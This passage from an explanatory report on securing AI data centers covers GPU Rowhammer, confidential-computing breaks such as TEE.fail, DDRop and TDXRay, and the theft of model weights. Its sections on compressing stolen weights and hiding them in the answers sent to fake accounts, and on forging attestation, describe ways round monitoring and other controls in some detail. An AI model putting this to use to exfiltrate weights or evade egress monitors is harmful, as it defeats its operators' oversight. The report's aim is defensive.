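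Nvidia currently advises using ECC and the IOMMU together, monitoring memory errors, and reviewing who shares which cards, according to a security notice from OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research. Nvidia says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. The triple-flip result suggests that it is safer to assume the IOMMU only limits this route. A complete fix would need new hardware.

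Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the newer Nvidia cards they tried, or on an A30, which has the stacked memory (HBM) typical of large training clusters. So far the danger is to workstation cards, which cloud companies also rent out. The safest remedy is to give each tenant a separate card, but according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026), that makes rented computing more expensive. The team had planned to publish its attack code on November 15.

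### Too much traffic to inspect

In an ordinary company network, much of the traffic worth inspecting crosses the boundary with the internet, where a firewall can examine it, but in a training cluster nearly all of it stays inside. This makes the traffic in a large cluster hard to inspect. As an invented example, suppose a company trains 100 copies of a model with 100 billion weights on different text and combines their gradients every ten seconds. At two bytes per weight, one set of gradients is 200 gigabytes. With a common method of combining them, each copy sends nearly twice that amount per step, so the 100 copies together send about 4,000 gigabytes a second. Inspecting it all would take about 320 firewalls, each handling 100 gigabits a second.

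More firewalls might not help, because accelerators often save time by writing directly into the memory of other machines, bypassing the operating systems where monitoring programs usually run. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that these networks lack the inspection points that existing standards depend on. The traffic also consists of long lists of numbers, so a stolen piece of the weights would look much like a gradient.

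Operators can still record who logs in, who opens a checkpoint, and how much data each pair of machines exchanges. They can inspect traffic more closely in the access zone, where there is less of it, and limit how fast data may leave. When an alarm goes off, someone has to decide whether to stop a training job that may be running on thousands of expensive accelerators. The think tank advises writing plans for such incidents in advance.

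Faulty hardware makes that decision harder. Some chips have defects that the factory's tests missed, and they occasionally get a calculation wrong without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. One bad gradient spreads to every copy of the model at the next exchange, and the damage may look like tampering with the data or the weights.

An attack can also look like a fault. During the GPUThor experiment, the A6000 logged nine uncorrectable errors in one bank in less than 18 hours, at which point it reported itself as defective and eligible for replacement. An operator who trusted that report would return the card and might give the attacker a new one.

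Repeating a calculation on a second machine shows whether the first result was wrong, and the history of errors can help explain why. If errors keep occurring on one chip regardless of who is using it, a defect is likely. If they occur on each card that one tenant uses, the operator should suspect an attack. This history may be incomplete, though. Lin and colleagues found that the card's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and that triple flips do not trigger the repair process that would leave a trace.

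### Training across several sites

One site may not have enough power or cooling for the largest training jobs, so companies spread them over several sites. Microsoft, for example, connects data centers in different parts of the United States with dedicated fiber-optic cables. The links carry gradients or updated weights, and may also carry checkpoints, training data and the scheduler's commands. An attacker could copy this material by tapping a link, or corrupt the model by altering the traffic.

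Guo and Tomlinson call for end-to-end encryption in AI data centers but do not specify a method for these links. Operators commonly encrypt them in the network equipment at each end, using standards such as MACsec or IPsec. The two devices first prove their identities and agree on a secret key, often with public-key cryptography, which keeps the key secret even if others can read the line. They then use the shared key to encrypt the traffic with a faster method.

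On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer public-key methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, with critical systems sooner. They had expected the move to take several years.

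The US National Security Agency (NSA) had already called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. The Czech site Lupa.cz's *Našli jsme slabiny v šifrování, které chrání internet* reports the NSA's warning that attackers are already storing encrypted data to decrypt later. An operator with links between sites therefore can't wait for a demonstrated attack before changing its encryption, because new encryption won't protect traffic that has already been recorded. This matters more for a patient's medical history, which will still be private in five years, than for a checkpoint from 2026, which may be of little use by then.

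The most urgent change is to the step where the devices agree on a key. Many systems can combine an old method with a post-quantum one, so that an attacker has to break both. A company that owns both ends of a link can instead deliver secret keys by hand and avoid public-key cryptography on that link.

Firmware may take longer because secure boot also relies on public-key signatures, and a root of trust that can't be rewritten is difficult to move to a new signature method. Since OpenAI and Anthropic have not named the algorithms, operators can't yet tell whether this affects their servers. They can still check which signature methods their hardware accepts, and ask for post-quantum ones when they buy more hardware.

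### A map without measurements

Guo and Tomlinson present their draft as groundwork for later guidelines, and it is voluntary for private companies. It may still become binding on some of them. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in a client alert, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), that earlier NIST publications ended up in federal contracts. The firm also observes that the draft describes security as a responsibility shared by operators, tenants and model owners, but that its actual measures focus mostly on operators.

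The current draft would be hard to write into a contract. It discusses threats under 14 headings and possible solutions under six. The solutions include stronger monitoring, zero trust and security by design, but the draft sets no deadline for installing updates, requires no barrier between tenants and does not limit how fast data may leave. The supercomputer overlay is more practical because each of its 60 controls refers to a numbered entry in NIST's catalog.

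NIST intends to use that overlay, which starts from its "moderate" set of controls, for its AI guidelines. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from the "high-impact" set, because it expects capable states to target the most advanced models. Its review came out five months before the draft, so it doesn't assess NIST's proposals, and it covers only sites where a single owner trains its own models. The stricter starting point seems right for those sites, but a data center that runs small models for online shops might reasonably choose the moderate one.

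The draft also covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, building, power and cooling equipment, supply chain and staff to a related NIST project, although they list supply-chain and insider attacks among the threats.

An operator can measure some of this before the final guidelines are published. Its engineers can time how long it takes them to find every server with a version of Nvidia's toolkit older than 1.19.1. They can try to reach a BMC from a tenant's container, which should be impossible, and put a harmless but wrongly signed firmware image on a spare server to see whether the server starts with it. They can also fill an accelerator's memory with a known pattern, reassign the accelerator to a second test account, and check whether any of the pattern is still there.

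## Keeping data secret from the machine's operator: confidential computing and the TEE.fail attack

Encrypting disks and network traffic doesn't protect the patient's passages or the supplier's weights while a server is processing them. Confidential computing, which Guo and Tomlinson suggest for the three-way trust dilemma, is meant to protect them during processing by doing the work inside a hardware-protected area.

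Engineers call this area a trusted execution environment (TEE). On current servers it is usually a whole virtual machine. Intel's version is TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia's accelerators have a matching mode called Confidential Computing. The cloud company still runs the hypervisor, the software that divides a server among virtual machines, so it can switch a protected machine off. The hospital therefore still depends on the company for availability.

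### One question on a protected server

Suppose the hospital's supplier runs its model this way. A nurse's question then depends on six steps:

1. **Start and measure.** The hypervisor starts a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts its memory with a key the hypervisor never receives, and trusted firmware calculates a hash of the software it loads. This hash is the launch measurement.
2. **Check the accelerator.** The virtual machine asks the accelerator for a signed report on its identity, firmware and protection mode. If the report is good, the two agree on keys and encrypt everything they send each other.
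3. **Attest.** The virtual machine creates a key pair and asks for an attestation report, a signed statement that contains the launch measurement and the new public key. The signature leads back to the processor's manufacturer.
4. **Verify.** The supplier's key server and the hospital's software each check the signature, the firmware version and the measurement.
5. **Release.** The key server sends the key for decrypting the weights, and the hospital sends the question and passages. Both encrypt what they send so that only this virtual machine can read it.
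6. **Run.** The virtual machine decrypts the weights and the passages, the model writes an answer, and the virtual machine encrypts the answer before sending it out.

If the check in step 4 fails, the key stays with the supplier and the passages stay in the hospital.

The processor protects the virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor. The link to the accelerator carries only encrypted data. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) explains that the accelerator rejects requests from outside that encrypted channel, such as an attempt by the host to read the accelerator's memory. When a model is spread over several of Nvidia's newest accelerators, they also encrypt the data they send each other.

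Like a signature on a software package, attestation identifies the software without showing that it is safe. In step 6, the supplier's program reads the patient's passages and could write them to a log, so the hospital needs to know what the measured program does.

### What outsiders can check in Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple faced the same question in 2024 when it launched Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, PCC may use personal data only to answer the request, must not keep it afterward, and must not let even Apple's staff see it. According to a passage quoted by Gruber (2024), Apple left remote shells and interactive debuggers out of the servers' software, so engineers have no ordinary way to log in and inspect them.

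Apple also promised to publish the software image of every production build. With the tools described in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, a researcher can inspect a release on a Mac, start it in a virtual machine, modify it, and check that the public log of releases is consistent. Apple released the source code of some components too. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports a reward of up to $1 million for the most serious kind of break-in.

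An outsider can therefore look for code that saves users' requests, but only in a copy running on their own Mac. The evidence that a server in a data center runs the same software comes from attestation, and nobody outside can see whether someone has opened that server and added a device. The security firm Trail of Bits argues in *PCC* (2024) that Apple's promise to keep no data can hold for inference, but not if Apple ever used the requests for training.

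### What it costs in speed

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models with and without confidential computing on a server with Intel processors and eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. Confidential computing slowed inference by about 1 to 3 percent with well-configured software, but by 30 to 40 percent in some standard configurations. It slowed training on all eight accelerators by 10 to 13 percent.

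The arithmetic ran at almost full speed, so nearly all of the slowdown came from communication. Each command from the processor to the accelerator took about 12 microseconds longer. One widely used inference program sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. Encrypting the traffic between accelerators also reduced the bandwidth between them by 10 to 18 percent. Better settings can't recover that bandwidth and can only reduce how much data the accelerators need to exchange.

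The nurse's questions are an unfavorable case because the model reads several pages and writes a short answer. Asad and Grunseid tested inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens with answers of 256 tokens. One model lost 9 percent with the shortest inputs and 14.5 percent with the longest. Another model, which divided its work so that the accelerators exchanged less data, lost 11 percent with the shortest inputs and about 2 percent with the longest.

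Asad and Grunseid both work at a company called Confidential.ai, but others have found losses of a similar size. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured losses of 4 to 8 percent on Nvidia's older H100. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure startup, attestation or traffic between servers, so their results can't show how much protection would slow a training job on thousands of accelerators. They also assumed that the protection was secure.

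### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company, van Schaik LLC, showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat confidential computing. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot to record the encrypted traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, but the team built one for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. They also controlled the server's operating system, as a dishonest operator would.

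The recordings were useful because these servers always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. An observer can't decrypt the traffic directly but can see when a value repeats. The team worked out secret keys by matching repeated patterns to known values. Intel's older protection for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but it covered only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version covers up to a terabyte.

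The attack affected the protections of all three manufacturers:

- **Intel.** The team extracted an attestation key from a fully updated server. With it, they could sign a report for any software, including software running with no protection at all. This broke TDX and SGX, an older Intel technology that protects single programs.
- **AMD.** They extracted signing keys from a program inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine. It ran on a recent processor with a feature meant to hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor.
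- **Nvidia.** They combined a forged Intel report with a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer. The pair passed the check while the accelerator work ran unprotected.

Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks remain outside the scope of its protection. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for planning no fix. Intel also told the researchers that an update could not change the memory encryption on existing processors.

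The stolen Intel key also endangers data that was never on the server it came from. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home, and use the key to sign a report for a fake version of the hospital's supplier. If the attacker could also redirect the hospital's traffic, the hospital's software would accept the report and send the passages to the attacker. Guards at the supplier's real data center could not stop this. Intel can revoke a key once it learns of the theft, but a careful thief would do nothing to reveal it.

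### DDRop and the missing check on old data

TEE.fail's interposer only observed memory traffic. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents one that blocks selected writes to memory. The processor then reads the old contents, which still decrypt correctly, and cannot detect that they are out of date. The parts cost $159. The attacker needs one short visit to install the board and can do the rest through software.

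On Intel TDX, the researchers started their own virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate virtual machine. The processor then signed a valid attestation report for the wrong software. With TDX in its default mode, they could also read a victim's memory without this showing in its attestation. Intel's optional stronger mode blocks the memory-reading attack but not the replacement of the launch measurement.

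According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, DDRop has a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP. A simple software patch can't fix the flaw on Intel's or AMD's processors, and both companies again pointed out that the attack requires physical access.

Vendors have some choice about which physical attacks they defend against. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) announced fixes for a different physical attack. AMD considers that attack outside its threat model too, but fixed it because it could do so in firmware.

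### Attacks that need only software

The manufacturers do promise protection against a hostile hypervisor, and researchers defeated that protection several times in 2026. The table lists attacks that don't require opening the server.

| Attack | Made public | Target | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | January | AMD SEV-SNP | Processor updates from July and October 2025 |
| Fabricked | April | AMD SEV-SNP | Firmware updates |
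| TDXRay | April | Intel TDX | Changes to the tenant's own software |
| Skyfall | November | AMD SEV-SNP | Processor update from August; platform firmware planned for November |
| Mior | November | AMD SEV-SNP | SEV firmware from August; platform firmware planned for December |

The Fabricked and Mior attacks come from related research at ETH Zurich. While the server starts, both change how the processor routes memory traffic, so the processor never sets up some of its protections properly. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that Fabricked succeeded every time. Mior also lets the host read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its reports, but the attacker must control the server's startup firmware as well as its hypervisor. The AMD dates for Mior and Skyfall come from The Hacker News' *Confidential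 Computing*, which adds that customers must get the platform update from their server's maker. Some servers will therefore stay vulnerable for a while after AMD finishes its part of the fix.

TDXRay is the most relevant to a hospital, because it recovers what users type. Before a model can process a question, a program called a tokenizer breaks the text into tokens by looking up pieces of words in a table. The host can't read the table's encrypted contents, but it can observe which parts of memory the tokenizer accesses. *OTRO* (2026) reports that, after a one-time setup, the TDXRay attackers reconstructed prompts with more than 90 percent similarity to the originals, while all the memory remained encrypted.

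Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) advises developers to prevent this in the software inside the protected area, which means writing a tokenizer whose memory accesses don't depend on the text. *OTRO* explores one way to do so. Until suppliers adopt something similar, the hospital should ask its supplier how the tokenizer works, even if every attestation report is correct.

Engineers find some flaws before anyone publishes an attack. In 2025, Google engineers spent five months reviewing TDX firmware with Intel's help, partly by searching the code with Google's Gemini models. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026) reports that they found five vulnerabilities, all since patched, and 35 lesser weaknesses and possible improvements. Step 4 therefore has to include the firmware version. Otherwise, the hospital could accept a report from a server whose old firmware still has known flaws.

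### Who the adversary is

Valamehr, who works at Intel, says TDX is meant to protect workloads "even against compromised hypervisors or malicious insiders". Insiders include technicians with keys to the server racks. Leaving out physical access removes the case that matters most to a customer whose main worry is the operator, because the operator can open its own servers at any time. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that interposers could be installed during delivery, or by a government that compels the operator to give access.

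The manufacturers' position is more reasonable for a customer who trusts the physical security of the operator's building but not everyone with an administrator's password, because a remote intruder can't plug in a circuit board. The table below gives a judgment for each of six adversaries, based on the attacks above.

| Adversary | Does confidential computing protect the passages? |
|---|---|
| Another tenant on the same server | Mostly; it adds a barrier behind the hypervisor |
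| A remote intruder who controls the hypervisor | Mostly, on a server with current firmware and a careful tokenizer |
| An administrator who works remotely | The same as for the intruder |
| A technician who can open the server | No, unless the building's controls prevent it |
| The operator itself, or a government that compels it | No |
| An outsider with a stolen attestation key | Only if the customer also checks which machine signed the report |

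Confidential computing still makes spying harder for a dishonest operator. Without it, one administrator could remotely copy data from thousands of servers. When patched servers use it, someone has to find out which machine will handle the hospital's requests and physically open it. Apple designed PCC to make that machine harder to predict, so an attacker can't easily steer one user's requests to a chosen server.

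Data centers therefore need both physical security and confidential computing. Guards and locked racks don't stop an administrator who logs in from home, which is the threat confidential computing handles best. But confidential computing can't detect an interposer, so it relies on someone controlling who opens the servers. An operator can require two people for every repair and inspect memory modules on delivery. It can also investigate and look inside any server that goes offline without a work order, because fitting an interposer requires shutting the machine down.

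The customer also needs evidence that a report comes from a machine in such a building. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking the server's location or accepting only processors on a list of known ones. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) covers ways to prove that a protected virtual machine runs in a known data center. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix and proposes that an organization vouch for the machines it controls. Any of these schemes would reject a key stolen from a server in someone's garage. But the customer has to trust whoever keeps the list, who may be the operator.

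Apple took a similar approach in 2026, when it extended PCC to Google's data centers on servers with Intel TDX and Nvidia accelerators. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company does not rely on confidential computing alone. It keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the system, and it can add entries but cannot change old ones without detection. For parts that could leak user data, it also requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers, so a stolen Intel key alone would not be enough to forge the attestation. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer, and promised outside researchers access to live servers in a research mode.

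### Taking the host processor out of the trusted parts

TEE.fail and DDRop target the plug-in memory of the host processor. The accelerator's own memory is sealed in the same package as the chip, which makes it much harder to tap. But Nvidia's protection depends on the processor's, so a forged report from the processor can undermine both.

One solution is to secure the connection between the processor and its memory. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes memory modules that prove their identity to the processor and share a secret key and a counter with it. If an attacker dropped a write, the two copies of the counter should stop matching, and the processor would detect the mismatch. This addresses DDRop more directly than it addresses TEE.fail, which changes nothing in memory. The design requires new memory modules and processors.

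Another approach is to let the customer deal directly with the accelerator. In GuardNN, a design by researchers at Cornell University, the customer and the accelerator agree on a key, and the host passes along commands and encrypted data. Even a false command from the host can't make the accelerator reveal the data, because the accelerator's instructions always encrypt what they write out. A prototype on a programmable chip ran inference about 3 percent slower than without protection.

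Researchers at Microsoft and the chip company Graphcore experimentally built a system called ITX into a real AI chip. ITX gives the chip its own root of trust and encryption engines. In tests on a development board, it slowed training by less than 5 percent. The chip keeps its working data in about 900 megabytes of on-chip memory, so there is no memory slot for an interposer. But a leading model's weights take up terabytes, and spreading them over thousands of these chips would create a great deal of traffic to encrypt.

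Neither design is a ready replacement for the servers that companies rent today, although the SL5 standard also includes requirements for accelerators. Besides passing along commands, the processor in a language model service runs the tokenizer, groups requests from different users and calls tools. If the tokenizer stayed on an untrusted host, the host could read the nurse's question. To prevent this, either the hospital would have to turn the text into tokens on its own computers, or the accelerator would have to do it. The accelerator's attestation key would also become the one an attacker most wants to steal.

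## Keeping model weights from leaving over the network: traffic limits and RAND's Level 3 controls

Confidential computing hides a model's weights from everything except the program that runs the model. An intruder who takes over that program can still read them, and many servers don't use the protection. To steal the weights, the intruder also has to get them out of the data center. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, far more than a password or a customer list, either of which would fit in an email.

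Companies can therefore use an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. If the cap is low enough, copying the weights takes weeks or months, and the company has that long to notice. The same limit would do little to protect most other secrets.

### How long two terabytes take

A model with one trillion 16-bit weights would take up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy all of it over an unrestricted link of 10 gigabits per second in about 27 minutes. If the company limited and monitored its outgoing traffic so that a thief could hide only 1 megabit per second in it, the transfer would take about 185 days.

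Suppose also that the company has a 1 percent chance of discovering the thief on any given day. The thief's chance of going undetected for 185 days is then 0.99 to the power of 185, or about 16 percent. The company would catch half of all such thieves within 69 days.

The thief can improve these odds by compressing the file first:

| Compression | Data to move | Time at 1 megabit a second | Thief's chance of finishing |
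|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 terabytes | 185 days | 16% |
| 4-fold | 500 gigabytes | 46 days | 63% |
| 16-fold | 125 gigabytes | 12 days | 89% |
| 100-fold | 20 gigabytes | 1.9 days | 98% |

To cancel out 16-fold compression, the company would have to cut the hidden rate to a sixteenth of a megabit a second, or raise its daily chance of detection from 1 percent to about 15 percent.

The rate and the detection chance in this example are invented. A company can estimate the rate from its own network, but the detection chance is much harder to know, because the intrusions it misses don't appear in its records.

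### Anthropic's limits and approvals

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced egress limits, which restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold model weights. Security systems can block the traffic when usage looks unusual. The limits were among more than 100 new security controls. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them preliminary and more experimental than the other controls, most of which follow common practice at security-conscious companies.

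Anthropic said it expected to lower the limits over time, until even a thief who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights out before being noticed. Setting the limits had already helped engineers detect and respond to intrusions, because they first had to find out what data was leaving and why. Anthropic also described the limits as preparation for an air gap, in case it eventually has to disconnect the weights from outside networks.

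The same set of controls included two-party approval. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's permission at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account still needs the second person's approval, but the protection fails if the thief can steal both people's credentials. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the intruder started the malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

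Two-party approval also doesn't protect the servers that answer customers' requests. These servers have to keep the weights in memory all day, so an intruder who controls one doesn't need anyone's approval to reach them. An egress limit is meant to slow down such an intruder.

Anthropic's "AI Safety Level 3" is a separate standard from RAND's Security Level 3, though the two are easily confused. Anthropic's standard does not cover attacks by state programs that specifically target the company, or by about ten other groups with comparable resources. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", which means anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Until a revision that same month, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". RAND's level covers insiders, so a company could meet Anthropic's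 standard and still fall short of RAND's.

### Stealing a smaller copy

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, studied how much a thief could compress a model. In their scenario, the attacker has broken into an inference server and can read the unencrypted weights, but cannot walk out with a drive. The company limits outgoing traffic to what its customers need and checks that all of it looks like ordinary answers. The attacker therefore creates fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the model in the answers those accounts receive (steganography).

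The number of days the theft takes is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the model's size in bits, c is the fraction of that size left after compression, E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of fake accounts, and s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. If the company detects the attacker with probability p each day, the chance of success is (1 − p) to the power of T.

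Brown and colleagues applied this to a model of about GPT-4's size, with an assumed 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights. They allowed up to 200,000 fake accounts, or 0.2 percent of an assumed 100 million daily users, and up to a tenth of each answer for hidden data. With those maximum values, the formula gives the following times:

| What an average user receives each day | Full model | Compressed 32-fold |
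|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

If the daily chance of detection is 0.1 percent, compression would raise the attacker's chance of success against a text-only service from about 0.2 percent to 83 percent.

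The kind of output affects the speed of theft even more than compression does. Adding images and speech makes the theft about a thousand times faster, because they take far more bits than text and so leave far more room to hide stolen data. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on different servers from the ones that send finished images and audio to customers, and limiting the traffic between them. A thief on the language model's server could then hide data only in a limited stream of text.

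Ten pages of text a day for each of 100 million users comes to 3 terabytes a day, nearly the size of the 3.6-terabyte model. A company therefore can't set a cap that lets all its customers' answers through but is too small for the weights. It has to rely on the thief being able to use only a small part of that traffic. Brown and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Greenblatt to compress the answers before they leave, which would allow a lower cap.

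### What compression does to the model

Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, often to half or a quarter of their original size. They need the compressed model to work well immediately and answer quickly. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and spend days repairing it, which makes much stronger compression possible. Brown and colleagues did it in four steps:

1. **Group.** They split the weights in each layer into small groups.
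2. **Replace.** They sorted similar groups into clusters, stored one typical group per cluster in a codebook, and replaced every group with the number of its codebook entry.
3. **Correct.** They calculated the remaining errors and compressed those in the same way, repeating this one to four times.
4. **Repair.** They rebuilt approximate weights from the codebooks and trained the model briefly on ordinary text.

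For example, a group of eight 16-bit weights takes 128 bits. With a codebook of 256 entries, storing an entry's number in place of the group takes 8 bits. That is a 16-fold saving, not counting the space for the codebook and any corrections.

The team tested the 1.5-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2, a downloadable model. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

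| Model | Bits per weight | Approximate compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The study's main claim is 16-fold compression with a loss of 1.6 percentage points, but this result comes from the smaller model at 1.15 bits per weight, which is closer to 14-fold compression. Repairing the compressed model took one billion tokens of training, about 0.01 percent of the text used to train the original. Brown and colleagues gave the same training to a model with random weights, and it scored no better than guessing, so the repaired model's knowledge must have come from the compressed weights.

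The exam score understates the damage. On ordinary web text, the repaired model's perplexity was about 50 percent higher than the original's, so it had become noticeably worse at predicting what comes next.

The 7-billion-weight model did much worse, losing 22 points even though it was compressed less. The team had repaired it with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of the number used for the smaller model, so the result doesn't show whether larger models are harder to compress. Someone who had stolen a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars would probably pay for a longer repair.

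Brown and colleagues also suggest that 100-fold compression or more may be possible, based mainly on their results with Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. They compressed it 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight, and the rebuilt weights were still numerically close to the originals. They lacked the computing resources to fully test whether the rebuilt model could still answer questions. Until someone runs those tests, a security team has reason to plan for 16-fold compression and to treat 100-fold as a possibility.

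Even the 16-fold figure comes from a model more than 600 times smaller than one with a trillion weights. The formula is also simplified. It uses the same daily chance of detection however active the attacker is, although 200,000 fake accounts would attract more attention than 200. It leaves out the computing needed to compress the weights on the victim's server. The company might notice this computing, though the attacker could compress the model in small pieces. The formula also covers only the period after the break-in, so it doesn't estimate how likely an attacker is to reach the weights.

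### Changing the weights to protect them

Brown and colleagues tested three ways of altering a model so that a thief gains less from stealing it. In one, they trained a small model with a penalty for weights that resemble each other, because compression exploits this similarity. The model became only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress, which would add about a day at most to the 12-day theft.

Another defense is to keep changing the weights without changing what the model does. Parts of a language model multiply two tables of numbers together, and many pairs of tables have the same product, just as 3 × 8 and 6 × 4 both make 24. If the company regularly switches to a new pair, the pieces a slow thief collects on different days won't fit together. The thief can get around much of this defense by calculating features of the product that stay the same in every version. Brown and colleagues recovered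 useful weights for one layer of a model after a few dozen training steps. Recovering a whole model this way proved much harder, so changing the weights might still slow a thief down.

The team found the third method, a watermark, the most promising. The company makes tiny changes to randomly chosen weights to encode a hidden 128-bit message, such as the time and the server where that copy was running. Adding the watermark takes about a tenth of a second on an Nvidia A100. The team could still read the message without errors after training the marked model on another 1.2 million tokens.

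That was a mild test, given that the thief in the same study compresses the weights and then trains on up to a billion tokens. The team also didn't test the watermark against someone deliberately trying to remove it. A watermark can help investigators trace a stolen copy, but it doesn't prevent the theft. Investigators also need to have the stolen weights, which they may never get if a state runs the model in its own data center.

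### RAND's 38 routes

An egress limit addresses only the last step of a network theft, when the weights are sent out. It does not stop somebody who leaves with a hard drive, and a company that watches only its network may miss the earlier steps an intruder took to reach the weights. RAND's 2024 report on weight security groups 38 attack routes into nine categories, ranging from ordinary tricks, such as persuading an employee to reveal a password, to a military takeover of the site. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, begins with attackers who run unauthorized code by exploiting either a known flaw that the victim hasn't patched or a zero-day, a flaw that has no patch yet.

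A company can use RAND's feasibility estimates to decide which attack routes to close first, given the attackers it expects. But each estimate is a wide range, so adding or multiplying them would produce a number that looks more precise than it is.

A long list of possible routes helps the thief, who needs only one to work. Suppose a criminal gang had an independent 5 percent chance of success on each of 31 routes. If it tried them all, it would have about an 80 percent chance of getting in. Real routes overlap, and a gang detected on one attempt may not get to try the rest. Still, the example shows why a company can't rely only on making each route fairly difficult. It also needs barriers that work against many routes at once, including limits on what can leave the network.

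In 2024 RAND urged leading AI companies to begin with seven measures: keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, harden the interfaces through which weights could leak, hire outsiders to attack the defenses, build several layers of protection, run a program against insider threats, and use confidential computing. It judged that none was in wide use and that companies could adopt all of them within about a year.

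### 262 controls for Level 3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on August 25, 2026, proposes 262 controls for reaching the third of RAND's security levels. The controls protect against 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND expects that a company could introduce the controls step by step within 6 to 12 months.

RAND adapted the controls from SP 800-53, the NIST catalog that also underlies the overlays for supercomputers and AI. That should help companies that already report against the catalog, since their auditors will know the terms. The table pairs measures that RAND or Anthropic has described for weights with similar entries in the catalog, though the choice of entry is a matter of judgment.

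| Measure | Similar entry in NIST's catalog | What it takes from the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt stored weights | SC-28(1), cryptographic protection | A copied file is useless without the key |
| Give access by job role | AC-3(7), role-based access control | Most stolen accounts lead nowhere near the weights |
| Require a second person's approval | AC-3(2), dual authorization | One stolen account isn't enough |
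| Block outgoing connections unless someone has approved them | SC-7(5), deny by default | Malware can't simply contact its owner |
| Limit and monitor outgoing data | SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration | A large transfer takes longer and stands out |
| Run only approved software on staff computers | CM-7(5), authorized software | An employee who opens a malicious file doesn't start the program inside |
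| Make administrators log in again every hour | IA-11, re-authentication | A stolen session soon expires |

The encryption and job-role measures come from RAND's 2026 security guide, and the others from Anthropic. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described two further controls that suit a company working largely in rented clouds. Its cloud settings prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its perimeter. Its sensitive systems reject privileged commands from unapproved network locations, so a thief can't issue them from home with a stolen login token.

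Rules like these can stop working when an engineer changes the network for an unrelated reason. Anthropic therefore runs automatic tests on new infrastructure code where it considers them appropriate. For example, if two machines must not be able to exchange traffic, a test checks that they still can't.

No one has yet measured how much adopting the 262 controls reduces a company's risk. The estimate of 6 to 12 months is a forecast, and the recent history of the largest AI companies is a reason to treat it with some caution.

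### Where the companies stand

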